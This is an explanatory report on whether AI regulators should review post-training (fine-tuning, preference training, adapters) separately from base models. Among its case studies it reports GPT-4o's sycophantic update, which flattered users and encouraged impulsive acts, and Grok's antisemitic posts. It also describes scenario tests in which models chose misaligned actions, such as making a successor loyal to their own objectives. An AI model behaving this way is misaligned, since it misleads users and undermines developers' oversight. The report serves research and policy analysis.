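# Regulating fine-tuning and preference training separately from base models

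## How a base model is given its values

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow. Companies that make chatbots and AI agents build them in two stages. They first train a base model to predict a very large body of text. In the tuning stage, also called post-training, they train it further on chosen examples, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and on material that developers derive from written principles. On the usual account, the base model supplies the fluency and most of the factual knowledge, while the tuning stage determines how the model uses them, including which requests it refuses, how frank its answers are, and whose instructions it follows when two people want different things. "Values" is shorthand for these regularities in behaviour and implies nothing about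 what, if anything, goes on inside the model.

One company often does the first stage and another does part of the second. For example, a laboratory may train a base model and tune it into a general assistant. A firm that sells software to hospitals may then tune the assistant again on clinical notes, and once more whenever the guidelines change. Anyone other than the original developer who modifies a model in this way is a downstream developer. Tuning costs far less than training a base model, so it happens far more often, and a developer can sometimes reuse one round of tuning on several base models. This raises the question of whether regulators should review the tuning separately from both the base model and the finished product.

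### From text prediction to ranked answers

If someone types "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" into a base model, it may continue with another patient's question, because many web pages list patients' questions one after another. It may also continue with a confident but wrong reply of the kind found on forums. The model is working as intended in both cases, because both continuations are likely text.

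The developer next fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The examples are questions paired with good answers, which people write or another model drafts. As in the first stage, the developer adjusts the parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to raise the probability of the next token, but usually counts only the tokens of the answer. After enough examples, the model answers the ibuprofen question.

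Examples show what a good answer looks like. They are an awkward way to convey that one acceptable answer is better than another. One reply might explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interacts badly with some tablets, and ask which ones the person takes. A more guarded reply might only tell the person to ask a pharmacist. Neither is wrong, and choosing between them is a choice about how much a machine should tell a patient. Preference training is how developers make that choice at scale. They collect many pairs of answers, have people or a model judge which of each pair is better, and train a reward model on the judgements. A reward model is typically a copy of the language model whose last layer the developer has swapped for one that outputs a single number, a score r. The link between scores and judgements is

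P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points 95%. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices that the judges made.

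Two features of the formula matter to anyone who might inspect a reward model. First, only the gaps between scores count. Adding five points to every answer to a question changes nothing, so a score of 7 does not mean "safe". Second, disagreement among judges makes the gap smaller. If 60% of judges pick the fuller ibuprofen answer and 40% pick the guarded one, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4 points, and the scores contain no other trace of the minority or its reasons.

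The developer then uses the scores to steer the language model. It writes answers to a stock of questions, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the parameters towards

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

Expected reward is the average score of the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model as it stood after fine-tuning on examples. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily this movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Without it, the model tends to learn to write odd or flattering text that scores well but that no judge would have chosen.

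This objective has a known optimum, at which the tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose only the two ibuprofen answers are possible, the reference model gives the fuller one a 10% chance, and the reward model scores it two points higher. The tuned model then gives the fuller answer 45% of the time if β is 1, and 86% of the time if β is 0.5. If β is 1 but the reference model was evenly split, the figure is 88%. The assistant leans slightly towards the guarded answer in the first case and heavily towards the fuller one in the other two. This bears directly on the policy question, because the reward model and the "values" it encodes are the same in all three cases.

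Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges that solution to express the scores in terms of the tuned probabilities. An answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its tuned probability to its reference probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. The preference formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the shared term cancels. The developer can therefore replace r(A) and r(B) with the scaled log-ratios and train the language model directly on the judged pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The developer doesn't build a separate reward model, so it has none to give a regulator.

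Developers may also train without a reward model in mathematics and programming, where they often reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. The checking program then defines what counts as a good answer.

### Written principles

The judges need a definition of "better." Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents that provide one for their main models, though the companies use these documents differently in training.

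Anthropic calls its document a constitution and released a new version for its Claude models in January 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the company uses it during training to generate synthetic data: example conversations, rankings of responses and guidance for particular scenarios. A model applying the constitution does work that paid annotators would otherwise do. Earlier versions listed standalone rules, while the new one explains the reasoning behind each principle, which Anthropic hopes Claude will extend to cases the text does not cover. Some fixed prohibitions remain, including a ban on help with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

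There is unusual evidence that the text is used in training. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own core values. The description was not in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts this and puts the published version at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. A model's ability to recite a document is good evidence of what its developer trained it on, but weaker evidence of how it behaves.

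OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its guidance under the values of faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Underlying these values is a chain of command that ranks instructions by source. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. Each principle also has an authority level. No user or developer can override a root-level rule, but a user can switch off a user-level rule by asking.

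OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is written mainly for people and usually aims zero to three months ahead of current models' behaviour. The post gives several reasons why production models fall short of the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and no training set covers every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the October version either and said it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

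An edit from October shows what reviewing such a text would involve. OpenAI moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from root level down to user level. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a line-by-line commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the demotion but reports a Claude model's assessment that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do. A regulator comparing the two versions would find the edit in minutes, but would have to test a model to learn whether it now deletes files more freely.

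### Adapters and weight differences

Tuning changes a model's parameters, and how a developer stores those changes affects what there is to review. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. A matrix of ordinary size, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning may change every one. Subtracting the base model's parameters from the tuned model's gives the weight difference, which has as many entries as the model has parameters.

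An adapter stores a change in much less space. In the common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer leaves the original 4,096 by 4,096 matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of corrections, which the software adds to the original. The two thin matrices hold 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.78% of the original's 16.8 million. The 16 is called the rank, and it limits how varied the corrections can be, because every row of the table is a mixture of the same 16 rows. At two bytes per number, the original matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and the adapter about a quarter of a megabyte.

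An operator can keep one copy of the base model in memory and attach a different adapter for each customer, or detach an adapter that misbehaves. A developer can also permanently add the adapter's corrections to the original matrix and ship the result, leaving no separate adapter file. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) points out that an adapter for a specialist field can matter a great deal in deployment even though it requires very little computation. An adapter for a matrix 4,096 wide cannot attach to one 5,120 wide, and even when the shapes match, developers have to test whether it has the same effect on a different base model.

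### Six things a regulator could review

"Reviewing the tuning" could mean opening any of the following.

1. The written specification. Whoever tunes the model writes it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs; a downstream developer may have only an internal policy, or nothing written at all. It does not fix behaviour, for the reasons that OpenAI itself gives.

2. The data, meaning the example answers and the judged pairs. The company that did the tuning holds them, sometimes along with a contractor that hired the annotators. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal and managerial study of modified models, describe two failures that start here. In one, a model falsely accuses a law professor of misconduct, because its fine-tuning data happened to contain several news reports of similar accusations at the same institution. In the other, a model gives harmful or suicidal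 advice in a sensitive conversation because the preference training left out psychological warning signs. A reviewer might spot the news reports. The missing warning signs are harder, since the reviewer has to think of what is not there. The data alone do not fix behaviour either: the same pairs applied to another base model, or for longer, give another result.

3. The reward model. The laboratory that trained it usually keeps it in-house, and after DPO there is none. As the ibuprofen figures show, its scores leave behaviour open until somebody also specifies β and the reference model. Afdideh and colleagues class it as an intermediate product of training that may need assessment as an artefact of its own, depending on its role and intended use.

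4. The training procedure: the code, the order of the steps, the length of training, settings such as β. This is mostly confidential, and the developer that ran the training holds it. Halving β nearly doubled the frequency of one answer in the example above, yet a procedure without data determines nothing.

5. The weight difference or adapter. A downstream developer that tunes an openly available model has the file. One that tunes through the original developer's paid service usually does not; the original developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access to the result. Combined with the exact base model, this object determines every parameter of the finished model. Without the base model it determines nothing.

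6. The finished model. The company that runs it holds it, and so does anyone who downloads it if the developer releases the parameters. It comes closest to fixing behaviour alone. Even so, the operator's system prompt, the documents that the software looks up, and the setting for how much randomness goes into each answer all still move the output.

The items on this list get harder to read as they determine the model more fully, which is awkward for a regulator. The specification is the easiest to read but constrains the model least. The weight difference determines the model completely once the base is known, but it consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would a policy. The data fall in between, since a person can read any single example but hardly all of them.

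### How much "fine-tuning" covers

A rule about fine-tuning would also need to define the term, which is currently used loosely. Afdideh and colleagues catalogued 48 techniques for changing an existing model, grouped into nine families, with initial training as a baseline for comparison. They described each technique by what changes, why, with what data, for how long, in how much of the model, and in what type of model. In the literature they surveyed, "fine-tuning" can mean updating all the parameters, updating some layers while freezing the rest, or training an adapter. Hacker and Holweg use the term even more broadly. Their scale of customisation runs from prompting an unmodified model up to distillation, in which a new, smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A single level on that scale, labelled fine-tuning, covers training on examples, preference training from human or AI feedback,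 and adapters.

The meaning of "post-training" also varies. Most laboratories use it for the tuning stage, but Afdideh and colleagues include methods that involve no training, such as rewriting a prompt or connecting the model to a library of documents.

Their best illustration is an invented entry in the change log of a medical AI system: the model "was fine-tuned on recent hospital data" to improve its performance and reflect updated clinical guidelines. An auditor cannot tell from this whether the base parameters changed, whether the change is permanent, or whether the guidelines went into the parameters at all. Their rewritten version describes two separate changes. The developer trained an adapter on the hospital data, leaving the base model frozen, and put the guidelines into a document library that the software searches when a question comes in. The second change involved no training,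 so a rule that applied to "fine-tuning" in the strict sense would miss it, although a doctor might notice it more than the first.

The catalogue's nine families overlapped heavily when the team checked whether they form distinct clusters, and the team now presents them only as a navigation aid. The scheme also has no category of mechanism for a change in the training objective, such as a new penalty for unsafe answers. Afdideh and colleagues call such a change "a highly consequential regulatory event" but leave it to separate documentation, and the technique's profile records only its purpose and data. That is a large omission for preference training, where much of the steering comes from the objective. These problems don't undermine the team's advice to name and document each layer of a deployed assistant separately, even when customers see one system. Those layers may include reinforcement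 learning for reasoning, preference training, an adapter, a document library and a prompt.

### The argument for separate review

Put as premises, the case for treating the tuning stage as its own regulatory object runs as follows.

1. The tuning stage sets a model's values.
2. A developer can carry the same tuning to other base models.
3. A reviewer can inspect the tuning and learn from it how the model will behave.
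4. Reviewing the tuning separately does better than reviewing only finished models.

Conclusion: regulators should review the tuning stage as an object in its own right.

Some of these premises could fail while others hold. If base models already have many of the properties people care about, a review that found no problems in the tuning would leave part of the risk unexamined. The training objective gives some reason to expect this, because its penalty term helps keep the tuned model close to its starting point. If tuning does not carry over to other base models, separate review could still make sense, but each approval would cover only one pairing of tuning and base model. Regulators would lose most of the hoped-for saving from approving a set of values once and allowing its use across base models.

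The premise about inspection is true of the specification in the sense that anyone can read it. But the argument also requires that what a reviewer reads predicts how the model behaves, and the materials people can read do the least to determine that behavior.

The last premise compares separate review with competent testing of finished models. Hacker and Holweg propose something in between. They treat every output as the joint product of the base model's developer and the customiser. The developer would test the base model against standard benchmarks, the customiser would test the modified model in its intended setting, and someone would keep a copy of the base model. (Their "base model" is whatever model the customiser started from, which may already have been tuned.) When harm occurs, investigators could give both versions the same input. If the original behaves well under standard test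 conditions, Hacker and Holweg consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. That seems right for many ordinary failures, like the false accusation of the law professor. That attribution is less secure when tuning brings out something the original model had learned but the benchmarks didn't cover, because both companies then contributed to the harm but only the customiser's model fails the test. Their scheme also separates the two contributions by testing the models side by side, so nobody has to inspect the tuning data or the reward model. An advocate of separate review has to show that inspecting them would reveal problems the two sets of tests miss, or reveal problems sooner or more cheaply.

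## How much of a model's values come from the tuning stage

The best everyday support for the first premise, that the tuning stage sets a model's values, comes from cases where a company retuned a model and users noticed that its character had changed. Two such cases from early 2025 are publicly documented in enough detail to examine.

### GPT-4o and R1 1776

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

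OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published days later, OpenAI scores each practice answer with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change, combined with others involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

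An invented example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but two points lower on user ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer leads by 0.7 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the reference model was evenly split and β is 0.2, the tuned model gives the candid answer 97% of the time under the old weights and 27% under the new ones, although neither the signals nor the written specification has changed. In the real case, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

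OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of its pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI never said outright that the base model had stayed the same, but it described the release as one of a series of updates that each involve new post-training, and the only training change it explained in detail was the new reward signal.

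In the other case, the AI search company Perplexity retuned another company's model, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and released the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. The original avoided subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, or answered with official positions. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to spot text about them. The company gathered 40,000 prompts that the classifier flagged with high confidence, dropping any that contained personal information. It then produced factual answers with step-by-step reasoning in R1's style and fine-tuned R1 on these prompts and answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* pointed out that Perplexity did not disclose where the replacement answers came from.

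Perplexity tested the retuned model on about 1,000 prompts covering the censored topics, using both people and language models as judges. The original R1 had censored around 85% of its answers, and the retuned model censored none. Scores on mathematics and language benchmarks barely changed. The largest reported drop was from 80.96% to 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model's reasoning as on par with the original's. Perplexity, which had no part in building R1, therefore reversed a conspicuous political trait with 40,000 examples and almost no other loss on tests that it designed and ran itself.

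Perplexity started from a finished DeepSeek model, though, so its tuning was partly undoing DeepSeek's. A smaller pair of models, which DeepSeek and Perplexity tuned from the American company Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, is a better test of where the censorship came from. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They wrote the opening words of each model's reply and let the model continue, which can get it to list topics it would otherwise refuse to discuss. DeepSeek's version refused a substantially different set of topics from Llama and appeared to have memorised answers aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Meta did the pretraining, so DeepSeek's tuning is the obvious source.

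Perplexity's version of the 70-billion-parameter model held up under the same questioning, but Rager and colleagues found that a quantized copy, in which each parameter uses fewer bits to save memory, gave party-aligned refusals again. Quantization uses no new examples and need not involve any training. One plausible explanation is that Perplexity's fine-tuning had suppressed the old behaviour through small changes to the parameters, and rounding erased some of those changes.

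### Which tuning step does the work

The evidence so far suggests that the ordinary example conversations used in fine-tuning matter more to a model's values than the preference data, which a regulator might naturally ask for to see those values.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' opinions through the tuning stage. It defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions five times each, covering 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand, and agreement was 92%.

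The team fine-tuned four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, separately on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and the model had essentially reached its peak after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised the neutral share by one point and the supportive share by 15. The datasets lean the same way as the models trained on them. Among the items the team sampled on these topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Yet developers typically use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, without intending to give it a view on immigration.

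Preference training on two popular datasets changed less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal to none, but some of their own figures show a larger one. No stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points, but on climate change, support rose by 20 points under PPO, a standard way of training against a reward model, and by 27 points under SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model.

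The researchers attribute the generally small movement to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in style and length and take much the same position. To check, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When DPO training favoured the supportive answers, support for immigration rose by 53 points in the smallest Llama model, which already gave such answers fairly often. When it favoured the opposing answers, which the model had rarely given, the model moved only partway and opposition did not become its main stance. PPO training that favoured support left the level of support unchanged. The team attributes this to the KL penalty, and a lighter penalty allowed larger shifts. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances a great deal, depending on how sharply the answers in each pair disagree, where the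 model starts, and the algorithm and its settings.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. It compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and then fine-tuned on Gemini's own examples with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two sets of models behaved very similarly in tests covering ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless and harmful requests, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. Google DeepMind warns against assuming that the result holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini. It also credits pretraining and fine-tuning jointly, since the models had the same pretraining and the experiment could not separate the two.

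### What the base model contributes

To separate the effects of tuning from those of the base model, researchers have to train several base models that differ in a known way and then tune them all identically. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours and trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the team added synthetic articles, stories and lecture notes about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

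The team then gave each base model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own objectives. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios matching the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
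| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same tuning, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, when told in the system prompt to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the matching scenarios, compared with 9% for the model first trained on good examples. A regulator who reviewed only the tuning materials would have seen the same materials for both models.

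The 25-point gap probably overstates what would happen in a commercial model. The safety examples in the tuning data dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests, while the scenarios tested for deception and power-seeking, so the tuning hardly addressed what the team measured. The team also left out reinforcement learning for reasoning and training on written principles, both of which are common at large laboratories. After tuning, the model whose pretraining included text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text, which is a reason not to predict behaviour from the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

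Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, wrote the desired values into the pretraining text. They inserted short first-person reflections, which another model had written from a constitution, into about 10% of the documents. They trained their main models, which had 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. After identical fine-tuning, the model trained on the reflections from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. The difference was only about 2 points in a smaller pair of models, so the benefit may grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

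The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning data matched the persona from pretraining. Fine-tuning on the datasets' original answers, written in a different voice, left most of it hidden. But when the team varied the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data from 0 to 60%, the models became better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) while their choices in the dilemmas hardly changed. Minder and colleagues conclude from this that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they tested only one round of fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, without preference training or reinforcement learning. It is also somewhat at odds with the immigration results, where DPO moved a model partway even towards a stance that it had rarely taken. Both count as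 "values", but a stance on immigration may be easier to change than a willingness to deceive.

The two pretraining studies also had different results on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training. After tuning, that model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such examples throughout. In the other study, reflections added only near the end of pretraining improved resistance to jailbreaks but not choices in the dilemmas. The teams used different documents and tests, and nobody has settled the question with a frontier model. If late insertion works, a downstream developer could add values to someone else's base model through ordinary text prediction, with little extra training. Developers could also use this method to keep value training outside a review that covers only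 tuning.

Pretraining can also affect how a model responds to later tuning. In an experiment with synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a larger share of misaligned examples in pretraining increased the spread of bad behaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task, but made little difference on the easiest.

### Reward models have a starting point too

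Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on judges' preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the reward model keeps some of the original model's leanings. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every word in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards words about relationships, such as "love". Members of the team had earlier seen the same split between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data.

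They then trained their own pairs of reward models on the same data with the same settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Training on more data reduced the gap, which became small with roughly 100,000 preference pairs. The gap did not close for reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. It also remained large in a pair of models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, using a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

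Single-word answers are a limited measure of values, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" won't concern many regulators. The starting models in these training runs had also already been tuned, although Christian and colleagues found the same leanings in the versions that had only been pretrained. The important result for a review of tuning materials is that identical preference data produced different scoring rules, so approving the data would not determine how the reward model built from it scores answers.

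Downstream developers have difficulty checking which values their models inherit. Many build on public models whose pretraining data they cannot obtain or change, as *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) notes. Tuning data can also pass on values from a third company's model. WildChat's neutrality is a likely example, since its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, but developers rarely disclosed in any standard form which other models had supplied training data or feedback. Users therefore usually can't tell whether a model's style of refusal came from its developer or from another company's model.

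### Changing behaviour without training

Values can also change after training ends. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt and started publishing its prompts.

In July Grok produced antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which for about 16 hours restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but outsiders have only the company's word for that, and the same instructions might have had a milder effect on a model with different tuning. Still, if xAI's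 account is right, a review of the tuning alone would have found nothing new, because the tuning had not changed.

OpenAI used the same method to opposite effect when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt before the rollback was ready. An operator can make or reverse such an edit for every user at once, within minutes.

### Reasoning training and the share of compute

The tuning stage also teaches skills. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics, programming and long tasks, and this can take more computation than everything else they do to the model. Composer 2.5, a coding model released on 18 May 2026, is an extreme case. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built it from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor's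 launch graphic attributed about 85% of the model's total compute to Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning.

Some of that 85% is further pretraining rather than tuning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that the model is pretrained further on a large body of code before reinforcement learning begins, and Cursor hasn't published the split. The additional training produced a strong model, which ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. In *Composer 2.5*, Cursor says it also worked on the model's communication style and on how much effort it puts into a task, so the same training effort shaped both its skill and its manner.

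Laboratories that train their own base models probably spend a smaller share on tuning, though the amounts are still large. Minder and colleagues say that some already run reinforcement learning with compute comparable to pretraining. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. If that is right, several generations of flagship models differed only in what this report would class as tuning.

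Research does not support a fixed figure for the best split of a training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In experiments that began with models of only 20 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the budget once the base model is good enough. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives pretraining the largest share and has the best share for reinforcement learning rising with the budget and then falling.

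The compute figures alone don't establish how much of this is new ability. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured how often a model solved a problem on a single attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 16. Reinforcement learning kept improving the single-attempt rate, but the 16-attempt rate stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest models. Much of the gain therefore came from solving reliably what the model could already solve occasionally. This may not reassure a regulator worried about dangerous skills, because a model that succeeds every time is more useful to an attacker than one that succeeds once in 16 attempts.

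### Where the boundary falls

No single percentage can answer the question of how much of a model's values comes from tuning, but the mathematics of preference training helps to show what the answer depends on. Rearranging the optimum described earlier gives, for any two answers A and B to the same question,

log-odds of A over B after tuning = log-odds in the reference model + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

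where log-odds are the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. In the first ibuprofen case, −2.2 from the reference model plus 2 from the reward model gives −0.2, the same 45% as before.

If the tuning data clearly favour one kind of answer and the penalty is light, the second term dominates and the base model's leaning hardly matters. Flattery in GPT-4o may be an example. On immigration both terms mattered, since DPO strengthened a stance that the model already leaned towards but moved it only partway to the opposite one. If the tuning data don't cover a subject, the reward model has little basis for preferring one answer to another, so the second term is likely to be small, or to reflect leanings that the reward model inherited from its own starting model. The tuned model's odds then stay almost the same as the reference model's, which is roughly what happened when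 Tice and colleagues tuned their models on toxic requests and tested them on deception. The formula is an idealisation, since real training stops short of the optimum and a model can generalise from one subject to another in ways that the reward scores don't reflect.

"The value-shaping stage" is therefore a fair name for tuning in the areas that a developer has deliberately trained, such as what the model refuses, how it talks about politics and how readily it agrees with the user. The name is misleading for situations that nobody trained for, where a regulator would most like some assurance. Late pretraining also blurs the boundary between the stages, because it looks like ordinary pretraining but can have the same effects as tuning. A reviewer also can't separate the values instilled by tuning from the skills, because a developer like OpenAI combines scores for correctness, safety and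 user approval to train one set of parameters.

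## Whether the same tuning works on a different base model

Developers often replace base models, and each time they must decide what to do with the tuning they built for the old one. If an approved tuning had the same effect on the new base model, a regulator could review it once and let the developer reuse it.

A tuning file can be compatible with another base model even if the resulting model doesn't behave as the approved one did. Compatibility depends mostly on matching dimensions and vocabularies, which a developer can check quickly. Checking behavior takes experiments, and the results differ for weight differences, reward models and data.

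### Adding an old weight difference to a new base

The operation is one subtraction and one addition:

new tuned model = new base + (old tuned model − old base)

The developer takes the change that tuning made to each parameter and adds it to the same parameter in the new base. If a parameter was 0.30 in the old base and 0.34 after tuning, the tuning raised it by 0.04. If the same parameter is 0.27 in the new base, it becomes 0.31. This requires no further training and no tuning data. The developer can transfer an adapter the same way, since it is a compact weight difference.

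This works only if raising that parameter by 0.04 has roughly the same effect in both models. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried it with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. They took the difference between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.0 and added it to the Llama 3.1 base. The table gives the scores in per cent.

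| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base plus 3.0 difference | Meta's tuned Llama 3.0 | Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |
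| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

The new model scored within 1.5 points of the tuned Llama 3.0 on everything except IFEval, where it did better. On MATH it stayed 20 points behind Meta's tuned Llama 3.1. So the old tuning carried over, including its limits, which is what someone hoping to reuse an approval would want. But this was an easy test, because the two base models were within two points of each other on all six benchmarks before tuning.

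Cao, Wu and colleagues at Meta (2025) did the same with the 70-billion-parameter versions in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* and reached about 95% of the tuned Llama 3.1's performance on average. Even the ability to call external software tools, which models normally acquire only during tuning, transferred. On API-Bank, a test of this ability, the score rose from 13.3 to 82.9, compared with 90.0 for Meta's own tuned model.

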